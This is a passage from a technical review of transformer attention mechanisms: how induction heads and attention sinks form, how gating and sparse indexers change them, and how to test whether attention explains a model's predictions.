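Experiments supported the predicted order. When the researchers froze the output matrix for the first 300 steps, the attention matrices learned nothing in that time. The output matrix still learned the right associations when they froze the attention matrices instead. But this theory predicts only the order of events, not how long each takes.

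*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) adds an account of when induction heads form during training. Each training sequence contains N pairs of an item and a label, all random vectors, followed by one of the items again. The model has to produce that item's label. The two-layer model uses merged query-key matrices, has no value matrices, and appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the output doesn't mix with what is already there. All weights start at zero, and each update uses the average gradient over all possible data.

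With vectors of 64 dimensions, this model has 114,688 weights. The researchers proved that training can move them in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model. The random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating them all leaves the average gradient unchanged, and only a few simple weight patterns are compatible with every rotation. In experiments, just three of the 19 grew large:

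- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that carries a copy of that item.
- γ makes the output copy what the second layer retrieved.

These are the parts of an induction circuit. Training only these three numbers, with the other 16 held at zero, gave nearly the same loss curve.

The order is again γ, β, α. Under uniform attention, the correct label's share of the average is proportional to 1/N, so γ takes a time proportional to N. The gradient for β also depends on the faint marks that the untrained first layer writes, which makes it proportional to 1/N², so β takes a time proportional to N². Once both have grown, α grows quickly. For long sequences, doubling the number of pairs should therefore quadruple the wait before α grows, and the simulations matched this prediction. The timing proof makes extra assumptions, including that only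 these three numbers can change and that the final item always belongs to the last pair.

### When real language models form induction heads

Real language models don't follow the quadratic rule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on web text and also examined Pythia models of up to 7 billion. They fitted this law:

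updates until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (batch size^0.37 × context length^0.62)

Batch size is the number of texts per update. The law's predictions, converted into numbers of tokens, had a 0.986 correlation with the observed numbers, and model size made no significant difference. Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about 35%, whereas in the toy model it would eventually quadruple the wait.

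Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs to learn from, but also adds distractors and puts the right token further away. Muşat and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited data in every update, so in it a longer context only makes learning harder. Their result may describe a real disadvantage of long contexts, but we can't use it to predict when a language model will form the circuit.

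Induction heads also form only if the text repeats itself reliably. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it as before. When recurrences made up 10% of tokens, induction heads formed if the following token was the same at least 30% of the time, but not at 20% or below. This result directly links the statistics of text to an attention pattern. The toy theories simply assume that every repetition is perfectly reliable.

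The heads' sudden appearance doesn't seem to depend on special training examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly across training. High-influence samples from earlier or later stages worked when the researchers moved them into the window where the heads formed. The heads kept developing even when they masked 95% of the samples in that window. This fits the toy theories, in which a steady push from ordinary data produces a long wait followed by rapid growth.

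### Why the first head looks one step back

An induction circuit for text needs a head that attends to the immediately preceding token. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) derives the choice of that position from the data. In the paper's sequences, each token depends on one earlier token, its parent. The positions of the parents are the same in every sequence, but each sequence has its own randomly drawn transition probabilities. If every token's parent is the one just before it, the task is to predict a Markov chain, and the solution is an induction head that averages over the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token.

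"How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent" proves that the gradient on the first layer's attention measures how informative one position is about another. For a token and its parent, the gradient equals their χ² mutual information, which is zero if the two are independent. The gradient is smaller for every other position, because information can only be lost as it passes along a chain.

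Suppose there are two symbols. In half the sequences each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and in the other half it differs from the previous one with probability 0.9. The paper's formula then gives 0.64 for the preceding position, 0 for two positions back, and 0.41 for three positions back. The value for two positions back is 0 because the two kinds of sequence cancel out. Attention to the preceding position therefore grows fastest, and the softmax reduces the weight on the others.

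The proof covers a reduced model with one head in each layer. Training changes only the position scores in the first layer and the token scores in the second, and the researchers train the first layer before the second. This order doesn't contradict the other two theories, because here the later parts of the circuit exist from the start, with the second layer already attending slightly more to matching tokens and the output already copying. When Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models without fixing those parts, the first layer's attention still came to match the parents. When tokens had several parents, each head learned one of them, but the theory doesn't yet explain how the heads divide up the parents.

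### A jump in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, also studied only the first half of the circuit. They trained a one-layer model on random tokens to output the previous token at each position. The model has no causal mask, so the first position can copy from the last. They used merged query-key matrices and took the limit of very large embeddings and strong regularisation.

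Their theory predicts which attention pattern is most probable, given the training examples and a prior that favours small weights, without following the weights through training. Uniform attention needs no large weights but makes errors on every example, while attention to the previous token removes the errors but needs large weights. As an example with invented numbers, suppose uniform attention has a penalty of 1 for each training sequence and previous-token attention has a single penalty of 300. Previous-token attention is then more probable with more than 300 training sequences.

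With softmax attention, intermediate patterns are never the best choice near this point, so the most probable pattern jumps. In the paper's main experiment, the jump came at about 300 training sequences, where the loss also fell abruptly. Networks trained with Adam matched the prediction closely across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. Linear attention changed more gradually, first spreading its weight evenly and then slowly sharpening.

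Lavie and colleagues conclude that with softmax attention there is no warning before the jump. The law from Aoyama and colleagues suggests that one can still forecast the jump from earlier training runs, even without any sign of it in the current run. The two groups of jumps studied also differ, because Lavie and colleagues compare separate networks trained on different amounts of data until they settled, whereas Olsson and colleagues observed a jump within a single run that had not settled.

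### Matching by meaning and sound

Both halves of the circuit appear in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in the prompt about Aunt Sally. A group of previous-token heads attends from "Sally" to the first "Aunt". Using query-key attribution, Kamath and colleagues found that these heads' attention scores come mainly from query features for first names and key features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The previous-token head in the toy circuit needs only positional information. Kamath and colleagues left that information out of their analysis, so the heads in Claude may use it as well as these features.

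At the second "Aunt", the induction heads combine a general preference for names with a more specific one for the names of aunts and uncles. The feature for aunts' and uncles' names plays the same role as the mark "follows red" in the toy circuit, but it is broader because it also covers uncles. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the keys at "Sally", the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunts' names.

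Literal matching can add to this. If the prompt names "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" then pairs with a key feature for "token after Mary", while features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other separately. The mixed pairs contribute little, so the attention score is roughly a sum:

score ≈ literal match + match between names of aunts or uncles + general preference for names

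The toy theories derive only the literal match.

Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. A query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line had paired with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

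In the rhyme example, the head differed from a literal induction head only in its query-key circuit. On the output side, it converted a feature for "this is a line break" into a feature for "say a line break", as a literal induction head would. The toy account of copying therefore applies to this head with little change, but the toy account of matching does not.

### How much in-context learning they carry

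The looser heads make it harder to test the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Researchers usually identify induction heads with a score that counts only exact repeats, so switching off the highest-scoring heads can leave many looser heads active. The result also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve later in a text, while many others test few-shot learning, in which the prompt includes solved examples of a task.

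Function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, are the main alternative to induction heads as an explanation of few-shot learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score on 19 language tasks. Few heads belonged to both groups, though the function-vector heads also had fairly high induction scores. Switching off each group in turn, except for the heads in both, showed that few-shot performance depended mainly on function-vector heads.

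Later work suggests that the two camps are partly measuring different things. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined three models: a standard one, one that had gained layers during training, and one that reused its layers. In all three, switching off function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than switching off induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the improvement that Olsson and colleagues had measured. The effect of removing induction heads also grew with position in the text, whereas the effect of removing function-vector heads largely levelled off.

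Induction heads can be indispensable when a task consists mainly of finding patterns in artificial sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three models. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

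Models can also improve at using language before they have any induction heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) trained models that started from the layers of an earlier "donor" model. When the donor was trained on English, the new model's advantage over an ordinary one in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, peaked at about 30% while only the new model had induction heads. The advantage mostly disappeared as the ordinary model formed its own. But when the donor was trained on an artificial language, the advantage peaked at about 15% before either model had induction heads.

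Theorists have also begun to study alternatives to induction heads. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found a "task recognition head" in small transformers. The head pools information from the whole context to identify the task, instead of retrieving a particular continuation. It could also handle new tasks, though under stricter conditions than an induction head requires.

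Induction heads therefore plausibly account for most of the gradual improvement in a model's predictions over a long text, but it is doubtful that they explain most few-shot learning. These recent experiments used fairly small models, so they don't show what share of in-context learning is due to induction heads in the largest ones.

### What the theories take as given

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit with the same basic plan as the toy one, in which one set of heads marks a token with information about its predecessor and a later set uses the mark to decide what to copy. Induction heads also form early in training in models with billions of parameters. But the theories of how they form mostly analyse one head per layer, so they can't predict which of a large model's heads will become induction heads.

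That choice seems to depend heavily on where training starts. In *What Survives the Reset*, three runs of the ordinary model with different random seeds produced 12 induction heads in different places, and none appeared in all three runs. When the runs started from the English donor, three of the four places were the same every time. The heads can also change later. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters and found that induction appeared early in all of them, but some of the dominant heads later lost the pattern and others took over. In the toy models, training ends once the circuit has formed.

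The larger gap is that the toy theories don't explain how earlier layers come to represent features such as sounds or family relationships, or why a particular head matches by one rather than the other. The theories give each token or item its own vector, usually at right angles to the others, so the only useful match is between identical tokens. Their reasoning could extend to rhyme if the residual stream already contained features for "ends in an ee sound" and "follows an ee sound". Matching the two would help predict where a line ends, so gradient descent would tend to strengthen that match.

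## Why many heads attend to the first token

An induction head attends to a token that helps predict the next one. But many other heads in large models put most of their weight on the first token of the text, which usually has nothing to do with the prediction. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads exceeded this threshold on natural text, and 91% did on strings of random tokens.

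The attention sink disappeared in the Llama and Mistral models when the text consisted of one token repeated many times. The first token is normally special because it can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing from other tokens. In a text of identical tokens, every position copies the same thing, so the first position's vector is no different from the rest. GPT-2 XL kept most of its sinks, probably because it adds position information to each embedding.

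### How softmax invites a sink

Suppose a head has nothing useful to retrieve from a first token and nine others. The first token's value vector has length 0.05, the other nine have length 1, and all ten point the same way. The weights must sum to 1, so if every score is 0, each token gets a weight of 0.1 and the head's output has length 0.905. If the first token's score rises to 7, it gets 99.2% of the weight, and the output's length shrinks to about 0.06.

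The head can still retrieve information from ordinary tokens. If one of them scores 12, it gets 99% of the weight. The sink works like a threshold, since a token has to score above 7 to get more weight than the sink.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a softmax head to attend to the first token. In one such task, the model must output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If the model gave an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero, that token's value would have to be close to zero, and the model couldn't include that token's content in the average at the trigger. A one-layer model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position.

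Ran-Milo also showed that a head can solve the task exactly without a sink if it replaces negative scores with zero (a ReLU) and doesn't make its weights sum to 1. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position. It describes what a solution must look like, so it doesn't explain how training reaches one.

### Active and dormant heads

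*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies how training produces sinks, using a toy task called bigram-backcopy. Each sequence begins with a start marker, and the characters that follow are drawn from the bigram statistics of Shakespeare, except after three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space). The character after a trigger copies the one before the trigger, so "a" followed by "t" leads to another "a".

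In a transformer with one attention head and one MLP, the head handled copying and the MLP handled bigram prediction. When Guo and colleagues switched off the head, the model could no longer copy, but its bigram predictions stayed the same. When they switched off the MLP, the bigram predictions fell to near chance, while copying stayed well above chance. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. At other characters, it attended to the start marker, which had the shortest value vector. The researchers call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

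To explain how this pattern develops, they analysed a simplified model whose MLP already predicts the bigrams perfectly. Except at triggers, anything the head copies from ordinary characters is then an error. If the start marker has a score of α and each of n ordinary characters has a score of 0, the ordinary characters' total weight is:

n / (e^α + n)

Raising α reduces this weight and therefore the error. Once α is large, the error is proportional to e^(−α) and the excess loss to its square, so gradient descent raises α at a rate that keeps falling:

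dα/dt ∝ e^(−2α), which gives α ≈ ½ log t

Training 100 times as long multiplies e^α by ten, which cuts the remaining weight on ordinary characters to about a tenth.

Meanwhile, the marker's value shrinks. When the marker's attention score is high, the head adds this value to its output at nearly every non-trigger character, where it could spoil the prediction. Training removes the harmful part, leaving a vector that raises the scores of all possible next characters equally and so doesn't affect their probabilities. With 64 characters, this vector is about an eighth as long as the marker's random initial value. Guo and colleagues call the process mutual reinforcement, because a smaller value favours a higher attention score, which in turn favours a smaller value.

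The theorem covers each half of this process with the other half held fixed. When both can change, the model could settle at any α, as long as the marker's value cancels whatever the head copies from the other characters. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a large sink, although one formed in the experiments. They probably differ because the analysis assumes the same mix of characters in every text. If the mix varies, no fixed value can cancel what the head copies in every text.

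### Checking the toy account in Llama and OLMo

In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head that was active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but had little effect on its predictions of Wikipedia text, as the toy account predicts.

They also followed the open model OLMo-7B through about 449,000 training steps. In layer 24, the average combined attention weight on the first token and full stops rose quickly to over 0.9, and these tokens' values shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. By the end, different words gave the first token nearly identical scores, as the theory also predicted. The theory's most specific prediction about training was that the first token's lead in score would grow logarithmically. It grew roughly that way over the same steps, but the researchers rated this result inconclusive.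 Most of the OLMo evidence comes from one layer and one short prompt about summer and winter.

### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain sinks by how they help the whole network. Each attention layer mixes information from different tokens. After many layers, or over a long text, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that the model loses the differences between them. Sinks slow this down because a head that attends to a token with a tiny value vector mixes in almost nothing.

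To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. But removing the marker may disrupt a model in other ways. In small models the researchers had trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

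This account predicts more sinks in larger models and in those trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with texts of 128 tokens, but many more with longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads had an average weight above 0.8 on the start marker in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% in the 70 billion model and 78% in the 405 billion model. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and saw a clear increase with size only in Pythia, but they used a threshold of 0.3, which nearly all the heads in the Llama models exceeded.

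### Where the accounts agree and differ

Both accounts treat a sink as a way for a head to do almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B as a real example of bigram-backcopy. The head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker.

Guo and colleagues argue that a head becomes dormant because its output would make the current prediction worse, while Barbero and colleagues argue that dormancy helps by limiting mixing across many layers. Over-mixing can't be a necessary cause of sinks, because they also form in the one-layer toy model, where no repeated mixing can occur. It could still explain why deeper models have more sinks. The effect of text length doesn't show which explanation is right, because a longer text also gives each head more irrelevant tokens to suppress.

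A better test would vary a model's depth while keeping constant how often each head has something useful to copy. None of these studies does this. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) comes closer by changing only the training loss of an eight-layer model. With a loss at every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention on average, ranging from 9% to 46% over three runs. With a loss only at the final answer, it received 4.9%, and retrieval was about as accurate. Softmax, depth and long texts are therefore not enough to produce a strong sink. The toy account explains this result, since a head can't harm a prediction that isn't scored. The over-mixing account could also explain it if vectors at unscored positions need less protection.

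Neither account fully predicts how other training conditions affect sinks. In the 60-million-parameter models of Gu and colleagues, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but not when the training data were too limited. Moderate weight decay increased the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink moved to the second token.

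Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models of about 7 billion parameters and found that the share of heads with a sink rose from 4% with 8 dimensions per head to 46% with 128. They suggest that a larger space makes it easier to separate the sink's key from other keys. Doubling the training data raised the share from 46% to 63%, which fits the toy theory's prediction that sink scores keep growing.

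Their experiments also show that the few extremely large numbers usually found in a sink token's residual stream do not cause the sink. Changing the model's normalisation layers reduced the largest such number from 3,818 to 92, but 42% of heads still had a sink.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) gives a third explanation, in which training tends to concentrate the softmax's weights. Sinks could then form even if they didn't help the model.

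### Removing the need for a sink

If sinks exist because weights must sum to 1, removing that requirement should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but made the weights sum to 1 again, the share rose to 30%. In models with a billion parameters, dropping softmax reduced the share from 45% to 2.5%, with a slightly worse loss.

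They also tested the role of small values by giving each head an artificial extra position, with a trainable key and a value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this position. When they instead gave the position a large fixed value, the sink moved back to the first token.

Gates provide a more revealing test because they leave the softmax in place. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token:

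gated output(i) = sigmoid(W_gate x_i) × output(i)

A head can now do nothing by closing its gate, whichever tokens it attends to. The researchers compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Separate for each coordinate of each head's output | 0.12 | 4.8% |
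| One number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% |
| Applied to values, using the attended token | 0.22 | 29.7% |
| The same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% |
| Separate for each coordinate, but never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% |

A gate that couldn't close left the sink almost intact. A gate on the values was also much less effective at reducing the sink, because it can't switch the head off for one current token and on for another. These results are hard to explain if softmax training produces sinks whether or not they are useful. They suggest that normalisation causes strong sinks mainly when a head has no other way to switch off. The best gate also improved predictions, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76.

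Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger models. Gates that used the current hidden state removed the sinks, while gates that used only the token's position or its initial embedding did not. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed an ordinary model and a gated one, both with Pythia-410M's architecture, through training. Attention to the first token rose sharply in the ordinary model's middle and later layers but stayed much lower throughout in the gated model.

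Experiments with gates don't distinguish the toy account from the over-mixing account, because a closed gate also prevents mixing. They do show that models can handle long texts without sinks. Qiu and colleagues extended their models' context length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens without further training. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ordinary model scored 31.7. The two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens before the extension.

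The design of the gate matters, however. In the 124-million-parameter models of *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), two other kinds of gate left the sink in place. What removed it was an extra term in the softmax's denominator that doesn't belong to any token:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(b) + sum over k ≤ i of exp(score(i, k))]

An extra term in the softmax lets the real tokens' weights sum to less than 1. With this term, attention to the first token fell to 0.5%, and the weight moved to the extra term. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has such a term, and its heads put 34% to 48% of their attention there instead of on the first token.

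Replacing softmax has been less successful. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) examines Softpick, a variant that needs no sink and nearly matches softmax in small models but falls behind in larger ones. Gates are used in production models. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports them in Qwen3-Next, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports them in the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5.

### When a separate indexer chooses the tokens

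The theories in the earlier sections assume that a head can attend to every earlier token, but some recent models first select a subset. In the model that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, a small component called the lightning indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and attention then runs only over those with the highest scores. *IndexCache* (2026) gives the number selected as 2,048. At the last position in a text of 100,000 tokens, about 98% of the tokens therefore get a weight of exactly zero, however high their attention scores would have been.

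The next-token loss can't train this selection directly, because a small change in a token's index score usually leaves the selected set unchanged, so the gradient is zero. DeepSeek instead trains the indexer to imitate attention. At first, the rest of the model stays frozen while the indexer learns to match the weights of full attention. Training then continues with selection switched on, and the indexer still learns by imitation.

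Theories based on the gradient of the next-token loss therefore don't apply to the indexer. Explaining it requires a theory of how well a small component can imitate larger heads, which may be an easier problem because the target is known. The gradient-based theories are still relevant to the heads of DeepSeek-V3.2, because DeepSeek added the indexer to a model that had already learned with full attention.

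These theories are harder to apply when a model starts selecting blocks of tokens early in training. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, trained a 109-billion-parameter model that used full attention only for the first few iterations. After that, each query could attend to only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, chosen by an indexer, yet the model performed about as well as one with full attention. In the toy theory of induction heads, learning starts from uniform attention, whose average contains a faint trace of the right answer. If the indexer leaves out the block with the right answer, the trace is missing, and the head gets no gradient towards that block. The indexer can't easily correct the mistake, because it learns only from the attention weights within the blocks it selected.

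Sinks seem to persist after this change. Lai and colleagues report that nearly every query selects the same early block, so they had to split the work on that block across many parts of the graphics processor. This makes sense if the heads still use softmax over the selected tokens and have to place unused weight somewhere.

To explain why a head attended to a token, we now have to explain both why the indexer selected the token and why the head gave it that weight. In a retrieval test in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), the indexer in one layer selected 58% of the tokens in the line that held the answer, compared with an average of 22% across all lines. It therefore also selected many irrelevant tokens, which the heads still had to separate from the relevant ones.

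*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that also compresses several tokens into one entry before the indexer selects entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a newer version of this method in most of its layers. An attention weight then belongs to a compressed entry instead of a single token. To explain why such a model copied "Sally", researchers would also have to work out how much of the entry came from that word.

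## What evidence would show that a theory explains a large model's attention

A theory can agree with measurements of a model's attention without explaining them. Several accounts of attention sinks fitted the data from trained models, for example, until experiments with gated attention counted against one of them. Seven tests help to separate an explanation from a lucky fit:

1. The theory should state its target. It may be about how training shaped a head or about why the head attends to a token now, and it may cover an average over many texts or a single prompt. Success on one of these can easily pass for success on another. Kamath and colleagues pass this test, because they specify that their method explains scores on one prompt and leaves out the competition between positions.
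2. Researchers should fix its predictions before they measure anything. A large model has so many heads, layers and checkpoints that some pattern will usually fit. For a study of how much explanations of one behaviour vary, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, registered the analysis and its thresholds in advance and drafted an abstract for either outcome.
3. It should do better than controls and rival theories. Beaglehole and colleagues' correlation of 0.93 between two matrices meant more once they had shown that random directions would give 0.53.
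4. Interventions on the running model should have the effects it predicts. A theory can match a part of a head that the model barely uses. This happened on TinyStories, where removing the predicted part of a query-key matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012.
5. A theory of learning should predict how heads change when the training data change. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed only if repetition in the text was reliable enough, but they measured this threshold instead of deriving it. No one seems to have derived such a threshold first and then trained a language model to check it.
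6. It should hold across model sizes and until the end of training. Induction heads form in models of many sizes, but the Pythia comparison for early attention weights covered only the first 0.4% of training.
7. It should specify how many heads and how much attention it covers. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which picks the right name to complete a sentence, has 26 heads according to Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*. That is 18% of the model's 144 heads. Counting heads isn't enough either, since a theory of sinks could cover a large share of Llama's attention without explaining how heads choose among informative words.

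### How a similarity score can mislead

Many of the results for these theories are similarities between a predicted matrix and a learned one, and such a score can be high for the wrong reason. Suppose a theory predicts the query-key matrix diag(10, 1, 0), but the head learns diag(10, 0, 1). Then:

cosine similarity = (10 × 10 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (√101 × √101) = 100/101 ≈ 0.99

Nearly all of this comes from the first coordinate. Without it, the matrices are diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), and their similarity is zero.

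The first coordinate may also matter least. If it equals 1 for every token, it adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the softmax weights. Suppose the current token is (1, 1, 1) and it can attend to two earlier tokens, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Without the division by √d, the predicted matrix gives them scores of 12 and 10, and so weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The learned matrix gives them scores of 10 and 12, which reverses the weights. The predicted matrix therefore gives the larger weight to the wrong token, even though its similarity to the learned matrix is 0.99.

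Weight matrices can also have a low cosine similarity even when they produce the same attention. For example, if we multiply both W_Q and W_K by −1, the new query matrix has a cosine similarity of −1 with the old one, but every attention score stays the same.

Researchers can reduce the first problem by removing whatever all the tokens share before comparing matrices. Comparing the predicted and actual attention weights on real text is a more direct check. Simon and colleagues report a related difficulty with the claim that different large models converge on the same internal representations. Support for that claim depends heavily on how similarity is measured. They also call the neural feature ansatz "heuristic and inexact", though it often predicts the strongest directions of a layer's weights very well, and those directions dominate a cosine similarity.

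### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A theory could predict every attention weight correctly without showing what the weights reveal about the model's answers. Researchers debated this issue before large language models were widely used. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a running state. A single attention layer then averaged the states, and the network used the result to classify texts such as film reviews and hospital notes.

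Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither was consistently true. The average rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste" and the alternative ones on "was".

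One likely reason is that each state in a recurrent network already contains information from other words. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The later layers of a transformer also mix information between words. For example, one head attended to the word "a" because that word carried a feature for Zambia.

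Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace could choose new attention weights separately for each text, whereas in a real model one trained component produces all of them. They first checked whether the networks needed attention. On two news datasets, networks that weighted every word equally did almost as well as those with learned weights, so changing the weights on those datasets could prove little.

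Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights varied from the starting point alone. The weights varied a lot on notes from patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising for those notes.

To find more realistic alternatives, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial network to imitate the original's predictions across a whole dataset while attending differently. They then gave various sets of attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word on its own. Weights that contain real information about which words matter should help this network too. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

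| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes in hospital notes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on both tasks. On a third task, distinguishing types of anemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. The adversaries could also match the original networks' predictions with quite different attention, though the difference was smaller than Jain and Wallace had found.

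The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious about attention weights. But they distinguish a faithful explanation, which describes what the model did, from a plausible one, which makes sense to a reader. They write that attention can be "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and that a trained attention layer might never produce their alternative weights.

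Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation but test it by removing text. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) deletes the most-attended sentences from a legal case and checks whether the model's predictions change. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith used a similar test in 2019. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they often had to remove many words before a classifier changed its decision, although the most-attended words usually mattered more than the least-attended ones.

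Later experiments on transformers settled part of the dispute. Raw attention weight was the worst guide to which tokens mattered in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests, so a high weight on a token doesn't by itself show that the prediction depends on it. But Kamath and colleagues changed a model's answer by altering only the keys of some heads, so where a head attends can affect the answer.

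*Every Component is a Lookup* gives each token credit according to its attention weight and how far its value pushes the output towards the predicted word, then traces that credit back through earlier layers. In sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the method gave "Alice" the most credit in 97% of cases in GPT-2 small. The first "Bob" kept its credit while the second lost it, which fits earlier evidence that the model uses the second mention to detect the repeated name. This pattern didn't appear in control sentences with three different names. Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters also showed the pattern. The method involves no intervention, so the researchers switched off components in separate experiments to check that its scores predicted real effects.

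None of these methods shows whether attention weights make sense to readers as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that this requires tests with people.

### When several mechanisms fit the same behaviour

The argument over whether a finding is *an* explanation or *the* explanation has come up again in research on circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that reproduce a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each as a series of logic gates, and most of the interpretations were incompatible with one another.

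Larger networks had many more such explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. Language models learn many tasks, so they could also have fewer, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models has to show why.

Three studies from 2026 looked for the problem in language models, with different results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task suited to induction heads, in which "A B C D" appears early in the text and the model has to continue a later "A B C". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens common or rare in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with common tokens also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits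 were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search procedure picked different versions of one mechanism. As a check, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Their tests did detect both mechanisms in these models.

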